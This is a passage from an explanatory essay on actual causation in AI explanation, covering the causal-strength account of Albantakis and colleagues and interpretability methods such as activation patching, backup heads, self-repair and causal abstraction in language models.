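According to the paper, the same results hold for a neuron that stays silent, with active and inactive exchanged and a threshold of *n* − *k*. The threshold should be *n* − *k* + 1. For example, an OR gate (*n* = 2, *k* = 1) stays off only if both inputs are off, so the threshold is 2.

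### A detector for dots, segments and lines

Albantakis and colleagues also analyse a toy image classifier with a row of three pixels, A, B and C, and three output units. The dot unit outputs 1 if exactly one pixel is on. The segment unit outputs 1 for the patterns 110 and 011, and the line unit outputs 1 for 111. The input is 001, so the dot unit is on and the other two are off. The paper identifies the causes below, and their strengths follow from its formulas.

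| Output | Actual cause | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| dot on | all three pixels together | 1.415 bits |
| segment off | B off | 0.415 bits |
| line off | A off or B off, undetermined | 0.193 bits |
| dot on and segment off | B off | 0.263 bits |

The cause of the dot label includes all three pixels, because a lit pixel is a dot only if its neighbours are dark. Although pixel C is the dot, C = 1 alone lowers the probability of the label. Three of the eight possible images contain a single dot, a probability of 3/8, but only one of the four images with C on does, a probability of 1/4.

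A method that masks pixels with black could not find this because A and B are already black, so it would identify only C. Under the modified definition, each pixel is a separate but-for cause, since changing any one of them removes the dot label. The three accounts therefore produce three different results for a classifier with only eight possible inputs.

The last row of the table concerns why two outputs occurred together, a question the earlier definitions did not separate from why each occurred. Only the full pattern 001 guarantees both outputs, but it fails the partition test because the dot unit alone gives as much information about the three pixels as both units do. The probability that the middle pixel, B, is off is 4/5 given both outputs and 2/3 given either one alone. B being off is the strongest reason the two outputs share. When there are several outputs, then, the actual cause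 need not be a sufficient set.

The links differ when traced forward from the pixels. B being off has all three output states as its actual effect. A being off affects only the dot and line units, because without further information it leaves the probability of a segment at 1/4. C being on has no actual effect by itself. Only the full pattern of pixels has the dot label alone as its actual effect.

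The formulas also work for noisy units and for units with more than two values. If a unit copies its input correctly 90 percent of the time, the input is the cause of a correct copy with a strength of 0.848 bits, compared with 1 bit for a unit that always copies correctly. An incorrect copy has no cause within the system, because the input made it less likely.

### Should every state have equal weight?

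The averages weight all input states equally, regardless of how often each occurs. Albantakis and colleagues argue that how often a state occurs is irrelevant to what caused what. In their view, the same change in the same mechanism should always have the same causes, with the same strengths, whatever larger system surrounds it. For example, if A is usually on and B rarely is, both still affect an OR gate in the same way.

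For a single output without randomness, the choice of weights doesn't change the actual cause as long as every state has some weight, because only a set that guarantees the output can reach the maximum strength. The strength itself changes a lot. If "prize" and "winner" each appear in a tenth of messages, independently of each other, only 19 percent of messages are spam, and the strength of either word rises from 0.415 bits under equal weights to 2.4 bits. Strengths measured with equal weights are therefore a poor guide to how surprising a decision was.

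The more serious difficulty is that the analysis has to include every state. Almost all combinations of pixel values look like noise, and a set of pixels that guarantees the output "cat" whatever values the other pixels take may have to cover most of the picture. The CIFAR-10 results with random replacement values also suggested this. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis needs the system's response even to states that are not typically observed. An engineer can obtain these responses by running the network, but they may have little to do with how it classifies photographs.

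### At most one cause

Most definitions let an event have several causes. Albantakis and colleagues think this becomes illogical once sets of events can also be causes, because A, B and the pair {A, B} would then all be causes of the same AND output. In the 11–0 vote, counting every group of six as a cause would make each voter part of 252 causes. They say this multiplies causal power beyond necessity.

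The modified definition avoids the first problem without a one-cause rule, since AC3 excludes the pair whenever A is a cause by itself. In the vote, the exclusion rule replaces 462 causes with one cause that could be any of 462 groups, and no fact about the vote could determine which. When Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle together, the rule implies that only one throw caused the shattering, and no fact determines which one. This is also strange, though less so because the account recognises the shattering as an actual effect of each throw.

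For image classifiers, the cause may usually be undetermined. MultEX found several separate sufficient sets in most photographs for the convolutional networks. Although those sets are sufficient only against a masked background, the result suggests that such ties could be common. Reporting all the tied sets would lose no information, but it would make the rule of one cause mostly a matter of wording.

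A tie can also include events that seem to have worked against the outcome. In Halpern's vote with the complicated rule, the result follows A and B if they agree, follows A if the other four voters agree, and otherwise follows the majority. A and B vote yes, the other three vote no, and the result is yes. Intuitively, A and B are the cause. By the paper's own definition, however, {A, B} and {A, C, D, E} tie at 1 bit, because A's vote and the three votes against would have produced a yes even if B had voted no. The paper's earlier version, in its comparison with Halpern, reports only {A, B} and counts the case as a success.

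The exclusion rule comes from integrated information theory. Readers who reject that theory can still use the formulas, since none of them refers to consciousness. But the theory is also the main source of the five requirements, so readers who don't share its starting point need separate reasons for each. A long tradition of probabilistic theories supports the requirement that a cause raise the probability of its effect, while only the arguments about redundancy just described support the exclusion rule.

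### One step at a time

The account identifies only direct causes, between one step and the next. This avoids a problem with the modified definition, under which adding variables for intermediate events could change which events count as causes. Albantakis and colleagues object to adding variables to correct a verdict when the system is a physical mechanism. If a lamp's switches act on it directly, a model with extra variables in between describes a different mechanism.

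It also means that the account sidesteps preemption. Albantakis and colleagues argue that once a model includes time, Billy's rock arrives either together with Suzy's, which is overdetermination, or later, when it can no longer cause the shattering. This argument works for the rocks, but not for a decision whose early steps determine which later steps take place, such as the rejection of Alice by the bank that checked only men's credit.

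Albantakis and colleagues note that applying the formulas directly from the first step to the last ignores the actual states in between. Alice's gender and her credit each guarantee the rejection, so the cause is undetermined between them, and each has a causal strength of 0.415 bits.

Alternatively, we can trace causes backwards one step at a time. Suppose the final step receives two signals, whether the applicant is a man and whether the applicant failed a credit check, and approves only men who did not fail. Alice's gender guarantees her rejection. Her not having failed the check makes rejection less likely, so it is not a cause. Tracing back this way therefore leads to her gender but not to her credit, which agrees with the modified definition.

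The same procedure gives a disputed answer for the switch that sends current through one of two circuits. The light is on because the first circuit is live, and the first circuit is live because of the switch, so following the chain makes the switch a cause. Measuring directly from the switch to the light gives a strength of 0, because the light is on in either position. Lee and Bareinboim would accept only the direct result. Whether the switch counts as a cause therefore depends on which method is used, and the 2019 account leaves the role of intermediate steps to later work.

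*When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) traces such chains of "causes of causes" in simulated agents. Each agent has a small network that evolved to sort objects into categories, and the experimenters varied the agents' sensor capacity and the difficulty of the task. They expected these conditions to affect how much the agents relied on internal states such as memories. Juel and colleagues report that their measures of how far an action came from inside the agent varied consistently with the conditions. This is a useful check of whether the method tracks something real, but it compares agents evolved under different conditions, so it cannot confirm the causes of any one action.

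### The cost of considering everything

With *n* two-valued inputs, the analysis must average over 2ⁿ states and consider 2ⁿ − 1 candidate causes. With several outputs, it must also cover every set of outputs and test the partitions of each. Albantakis and colleagues concede that an exhaustive analysis is feasible only for rather small systems.

Their research group offers an interactive example on the Center for Sleep and Consciousness' page *Actual Causation*. It uses a small classifier trained on the Iris data, a standard collection of flower measurements, with each flower encoded as ten bits. Ten bits allow 1,024 input states and 1,023 candidate causes, few enough for a computer to check them all easily. The tumour scan has 144 pixels, which is too many for a complete search.

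In the example, the program converts each hidden neuron's continuous activation to 1 if it is above zero and 0 otherwise. The analysis therefore ignores how strongly a neuron is active, although the next layer of the original network responds to that strength. The Center for Sleep and Consciousness presents the example as a way to develop practical approximations.

For a single output without randomness, the candidates for the actual cause are the sufficient sets, so the solvers from logic-based explanation can look for one without computing any causal strengths. Running the network on random inputs gives an estimate of π(*y*) unless the output is very rare. The score of Urbaniak and colleagues also relies on sampling, but it can use the intermediate steps of a decision, which an average over all states of the inputs leaves out.

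## Components inside deep networks as causes

A deep network has many layers of steps between its input and output, and an experimenter can hold any step fixed while changing another. The experimenter can therefore run the contingencies of the modified definition as experiments.

Most of these experiments use language models, which predict the next word of a text. The usual design is the transformer. Each of its layers contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier words, and a small feedforward network known as an MLP. Every head and MLP reads a running total and adds its output to it. At the end, the model turns the total into a score, or logit, for each possible next word.

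### Patching one activation

Activation patching measures how much one part of a model matters for a prediction. Mueller explains it with the text "The manager", which a model should continue with "is" rather than "are":

1. Choose a second text that differs as little as possible but needs the other answer, here "The managers".
2. Run the model on the second text and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
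3. Run the model on the original text and record how far the logit for "is" exceeds the logit for "are".
4. Run the original text again, overwrite the head's activation with the saved one, and let all later components respond.
5. Record the lead of "is" again. The change is the head's effect.

This is the but-for test for a single component. The candidate cause is the head's activation on the original text, the alternative is its activation on the other text, and the experimenter holds nothing else fixed. The test is graded because it measures how far the lead moves, not just whether the answer changes. If patching reduces the lead from 3 logits to 1, the head is not a but-for cause of the model preferring "is", but it is a but-for cause of the lead being at least 2. Researchers usually keep the components whose effect exceeds a cut-off, which, as Mueller notes, turns the graded results into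 a yes-or-no list.

Mueller calls this change an indirect effect because it is the part of the input's influence that passes through the head. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call the same measurement a total effect because it includes every route from the component to the output.

Work on image networks had already gone beyond the but-for test. In 2021, Debbi scored the filters of these networks by their responsibility for a classification. A filter is a pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. Patching filters one at a time would miss every filter with a responsibility below 1.

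### Heads that take over

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The published version describes 28 attention heads in seven main classes. "Name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. "Backup name movers" normally do not, but take over if an experimenter knocks out the regular ones. "Negative name movers" lower the score of the name the others promote.

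McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in a different model, a 32-layer version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's preferred answer. They also measured what each later layer added to that logit before and after the replacement.

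In one language model, disabling an attention layer often made a later attention layer add more to the answer than before. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. The two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing such backups.

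McGrath and colleagues asked which layers are responsible for the output, the one that acts in the intact network or those that compensate after its removal. They suggested that Halpern's theory might help answer this, but did not apply it.

### A head and its backup

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the score for an answer, and the model gives the answer if the score is at least 1.0. A backup adds 0.3 while the head is working and 1.5 if the head is gone.

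| Intervention | Head | Backup | Score | Answer given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | yes |
| remove the head | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| remove the head, hold the backup at 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | no |
| remove the backup | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | yes |

Removing the head does not change the network's answer, so the head is not a but-for cause. But the backup added only 0.3 in the intact run, and if we hold it at that value, removing the head prevents the answer. The modified definition therefore counts the head as a cause, with the backup's actual value as the contingency, just as it counted Suzy's throw as a cause by holding fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. The backup is not a cause, since removing it still leaves a score of 2.0 and the head's output does not depend on it. In this case, the answer to McGrath and colleagues' question is the head, the component that acted in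 the intact network.

Mueller also describes backup heads as preemption, and he writes that simple ablation (removing one component) would find the preempting component but not the backup. In this example, removing the head does not reveal it as a cause of the answer, but it does lower the score by 0.8. A researcher who looks at scores would therefore notice the head but would measure less than half of its real contribution. If the backup added 2.3 after the head's removal, the score would not change either. Ablation therefore finds the preempting component only when the compensation is partial and the measurement is graded. Mueller is right that removing the backup alone would not reveal the 1.5 it can supply, but this matters only for predicting how a damaged network would behave, because the backup did not cause the answer here.

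### Direct effects and path patching

McGrath and colleagues define a component's direct effect as the change in the output when we change the component and reset every other component to its value in the original run. Holding the other components at their actual values is a contingency, so if the output changes enough to reverse the decision, the component passes AC2 and is an actual cause. In the example, the head's direct effect is 2.0 and its total effect is 0.8. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair as the difference between the two, here 1.2.

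A component can also be a cause without having any direct effect. In GPT-2 small, for instance, some heads detect the repeated name and influence the answer only through the name mover heads. Freezing every other component would block their influence. The modified definition lets us freeze the backup heads while letting the name movers respond.

Path patching gives similar control over a single connection by changing what one receiver gets from a component while the other receivers still get the original signal. If we remove the head's signal only from the final score, the backup still receives it and stays at 0.3, so the score falls to 0.3. In this example, patching the direct path is therefore the same test as holding the backup fixed.

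In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this kind on Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same data. They used the task with Mary and John. In each model they removed enough of the heads that copy the right name to take away about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the removal while holding selected backup heads at their original outputs, and again while also holding the heads that normally suppress the right name. The table shows average changes over 2,000 prompts.

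| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the lead, nothing held | Fall with backups held | Fall with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
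| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

In the three smallest models, removing the heads slightly increased the average lead of the right name, so simple ablation would suggest that these heads were useless or harmful. Holding the other heads fixed shows that they were supporting the answer. This contingency therefore identifies components that ablation misses. In the larger models, ablation does find them, because the other heads compensate less for their removal.

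The last column also shows a risk in choosing contingencies, because the size of the effect depends on which responses the experimenter blocks. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the lead fell by twice as much as the removed heads had contributed directly. Gupta and colleagues held fixed the backup heads whose responses had helped the answer and let the other components respond. The modified definition allows this choice because it requires only one witness.

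### Backup or counterweight

A component's total effect can also be smaller than its direct effect because another component was already opposing it. Suppose a model again needs a score of 1.0. A head adds 2.0, a suppressor responds to the head by subtracting 1.8, and the rest of the model adds 1.1.

| Intervention | Rest | Head | Suppressor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.1 | 2.0 | −1.8 | 1.3 |
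| remove the head | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| remove the head, hold the suppressor at −1.8 | 1.1 | 0 | −1.8 | −0.7 |

The modified definition counts this head as a cause too. But the head's support was needed only to offset opposition that the head itself had triggered, as with the antidote that prompted the poisoning. Without a judgement about what is normal, the definition does not distinguish such a head from one that helped produce the decision.

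Recent experiments suggest that counterweights are common. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed this signal in steps from its value on a true statement to its value on the matching false one, or the reverse, instead of just removing it. At each step, they measured how much 81 later units contributed to the verdict.

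When the main signal changed, 68 of the 81 units responded roughly in proportion, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on only when the main signal fails should stay flat and then jump. Of the 68, 52 moved in the opposite direction to the main signal and 16 moved in the same direction. Straight lines fitted to three settings also predicted results at settings in between. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is an always-present influence that removal merely reveals, and that no backup has to switch on.

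They extend this conclusion to the backup heads in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule and moved against the main signal. But a line with this slope does not show that a head opposed the answer in the intact model, because the backup in our example, which added 0.3 and then 1.5, could also respond in proportion to the loss. To tell a backup from a counterweight, we need to know whether the head's original contribution was positive or negative.

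Gupta and colleagues made this separation in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. After they removed ten heads, other components restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from increased support by the remaining components, and the rest from a final rescaling step. Among the Pythia models, suppression equaled about a quarter of the lead in the smallest (410 million parameters) and about 5 percent in the largest (12 billion). This difference helps explain why the smallest model recovered so much better.

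### Redundant components

Overdetermination is harder to find than preemption, because no component has to change its behaviour when another is removed. Mueller gives the example of two neurons that each push a third close to its maximum. Removing either has little effect, so a search over single components misses both. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a component may have had a role even if ablating it changes nothing.

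Mueller cautions against accepting a few missed components in return for a faster search, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the search would then keep missing the same kinds.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) suggests how much such searches can miss. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next last time. Removing the five most active ones destroyed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the gain from repetition, depending on the model. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, removing a connected group of 443 of the 1,024 heads destroyed 97.1 percent, while removing the same number of other heads destroyed only 2.9 percent. These figures do not show whether the heads outside the top five were contributing all along or took over after those five were removed.

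Redundancy can also change during training. In a very small Pythia model, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested two heads that attend to words clarifying an ambiguous word's meaning. Early in training, removing both heads did much more damage than removing either one alone. By the end, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both.

### Patching in both directions

Mueller's main remedy is to patch in both directions. Noising inserts an activation from the altered text into the original run, and denoising restores an original activation in the run on the altered text.

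*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses AND, OR and ADDER gates to explain what noising and denoising each find. Noising one input turns off an AND gate but not an OR gate, while denoising one input turns on an OR gate but not an AND gate. An ADDER sums the separate contributions of its inputs, and both noising and denoising find those inputs.

In the terms used for pixels, noising one component at a time finds contrastive sets with a single member, and denoising one at a time finds sufficient sets with a single member. Even together, the two tests miss larger sets. Suppose a unit fires if at least two of its three inputs are active, and all three are active. Noising one input leaves two active, and denoising one restores only one, so neither test finds anything. But under the modified definition, every pair of inputs is a cause.

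Chen and colleagues ran both directions on GPT-2 small to look for circuits, which are parts of the network that carry out a particular task. They sorted the connections between components by which direction revealed them. In the task with Mary and John, OR gates almost always combined components with the same function, while AND gates usually combined components with different functions. We would expect this if OR gates connect backups.

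Circuits found by patching in both directions varied less between repeated searches than circuits found by noising alone, and removing them damaged performance more. But they did not reproduce the model's output any better than noising-only circuits of the same size, and Chen and colleagues accept that their contribution is mostly theoretical. Their check on the OR gates is also partly circular, because they report that removing a single OR connection had little effect, but they had classified it as OR because noising did not find it.

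Denoising works well for the head and its backup. If both are inactive on the altered text, restoring the head's activation of 2.0 produces the answer, while restoring the backup's 0.3 does not. Mueller recommends a broader version, which injects high activations into inactive components. Raising the backup to 1.5 would produce the answer, so this test would count the backup as a cause even though it was not one. The broader version tests what a component could have done with any value, rather than what its actual activity was enough to do. Halpern's definitions differ in the same way.

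### Testing sets of components

Another remedy is to test combinations. The Pythia model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and over 178 million sets of three, so a complete search is possible only for a small group chosen in advance.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, searched groups of 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets each. One of his questions was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", a model first has to identify the main character, Simba. Yavuz ran the models on the simpler question of who the main character is, saved the activations of 12 neurons, and inserted them into the run on the full question. Three small language models then preferred "Simba". Across all his questions, the change reversed the models' preference in 28 of 32 cases, while changing random neurons never did.

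The whole group was rarely necessary. Four to eight neurons were enough for the *Lion King* question, depending on the model, and a single neuron was enough for some other questions. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, Yavuz found two non-overlapping sets of neurons that each reversed the preference.

He describes these as alternative sets, and they are alternative ways to change the answer. If changing either set removes the answer, the answer needed something from both. If the sets were backups for each other, each able to produce the answer alone, he would have seen no effect until he changed both.

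Such pairs were also more common when the model's original answer had only a small lead. They occurred in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4 logits and in 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the 4-logit threshold after seeing some of the results, but we would expect this pattern from voting, where many small groups can reverse a close result.

His search has two limits as a test for actual causes. It covers only neurons he had selected, mostly for their individual effects, so it may miss neurons that matter only together. It also lets every unpatched neuron respond. A set that reverses the answer contains an actual cause, but a smaller set might have reversed it if he had held some later neurons fixed.

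### When dependence does not carry through

Mueller's other problem is that but-for dependence is not always transitive. Each event in a chain may depend on the one before it, yet the last may not depend on the first. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. He would not have ducked without the boulder, and he would not have survived without ducking. But he would also have survived if there had been no boulder, so his survival does not depend on it.

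The modified definition gives the same result. Let *A* be 1 if the boulder rolls, let *D* be 1 if he ducks, with *D* = *A*, and let survival be max(1 − *A*, *D*). Setting *A* to 0 leaves him alive, whether or not we hold *D* at 1. The boulder is therefore not a cause of his survival, although it causes him to duck and ducking causes him to survive.

According to a result by Halpern that Mueller cites, dependence is transitive along a chain of variables if the middle variable lies on every path from the first to the last, and the first can give it any of its values. Single neurons rarely meet this condition, because a signal can usually travel through many other neurons in the same layer. Every path passes through the model's whole running total at one layer, but that total combines so much information that it is hard to interpret. Mueller concludes that dependence in neural networks will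 usually not be transitive. Halpern's result does not show this, because dependence can be transitive without meeting the condition. But it is not guaranteed to be, so a researcher has to test directly whether the last variable depends on the first.

This matters for methods that keep only components with an effect on the final output. Mueller's case study uses the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, which can continue a numbered list by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. An earlier study had broken down the model's activations into features, patterns that people can often interpret. It found a feature in the fourth layer that promotes the next number, but nothing that explained how it arose.

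Mueller repeated the search with the activation of that feature as the outcome, in place of the predicted word. He found a chain leading up to it:

- Early features respond to particular numbers and to the commas between them.
- Later ones respond to lists of numbers, and then to increasing sequences.
- These features, together with ones that detect repetition, activate the feature that promotes the next number.

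Mueller therefore recommends keeping some local dependencies, meaning components that affect a later component without clearly affecting the output. The theory supports this, because "why did this feature activate?" and "why did the model predict 4?" are questions about different outcomes and can have different causes. Keeping these components makes the list longer. The search also found features that respond to numbers in citations, which probably reflect the texts he used and have little to do with counting. He suggests using more varied texts and checking the results on new ones.

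### Does a simpler causal model describe the network?

Most people still could not follow an explanation that only lists heads and features. Causal abstraction tests whether a simpler causal model describes what the network does. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the simpler model is correct if interventions on its variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network.

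Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. To test this, we find activations that might represent *S* and record them while the network runs on (4, 5, 9). We then run it on (1, 2, 3) with the recorded activations inserted. If we are right, the output will be 9 + 3 = 12. If the network instead computes *b* + *c* first, replacing that sum with its value from the first run gives 1 + 14 = 15. Both methods give the correct sum for every input, so we can distinguish them only by intervening on the intermediate step. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report how often the prediction is right.

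A good test also checks what should not change. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) notes that patching a variable should affect the outputs that depend on it in the simpler model and ideally no others.

A model can describe a network correctly and still explain little about it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, which is correct but useless. At the other extreme, *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) treats a task's input-output pairs as a causal model with just two variables, which describes the network without explaining any step. Useful models have a level of detail between these extremes, and someone has to choose it.

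Even then, more than one model may fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small networks trained on simple tasks and, according to Yavuz's summary, found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. We would expect redundancy to produce several circuits that are each sufficient for a behaviour, just as an image can have many sufficient sets. Several interpretations of one circuit are more troubling for actual causation, because the choice of variables can change which events count as causes.

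*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) raises a more serious objection. A network may spread the value of *S* over many neurons, so researchers need a map from activations to values of *S*. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, it can do the computation itself. With complex maps, the experimenters matched more than 80 percent of the predictions even in untrained networks with random weights. They conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative unless we restrict the map in advance. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, but these miss anything that a network represents nonlinearly.

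The result does not undermine the test when someone patches particular heads or neurons, because patching them does not use a flexible map. The test still relies on other assumptions. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state these openly, including the assumptions that patching does not activate a dormant circuit and that the match with the simpler model survives intervention.

These assumptions matter in a case like Alice's, where the cause of the rejection depended on whether the bank checked gender or credit first. If a neural network made the decision, an auditor could use causal abstraction to find out which procedure it follows. With an unrestricted map, both procedures might fit the network, so the auditor could blame either Alice's gender or her credit. A fixed, simple map and a comparison with an untrained network would make the finding much harder to dismiss.
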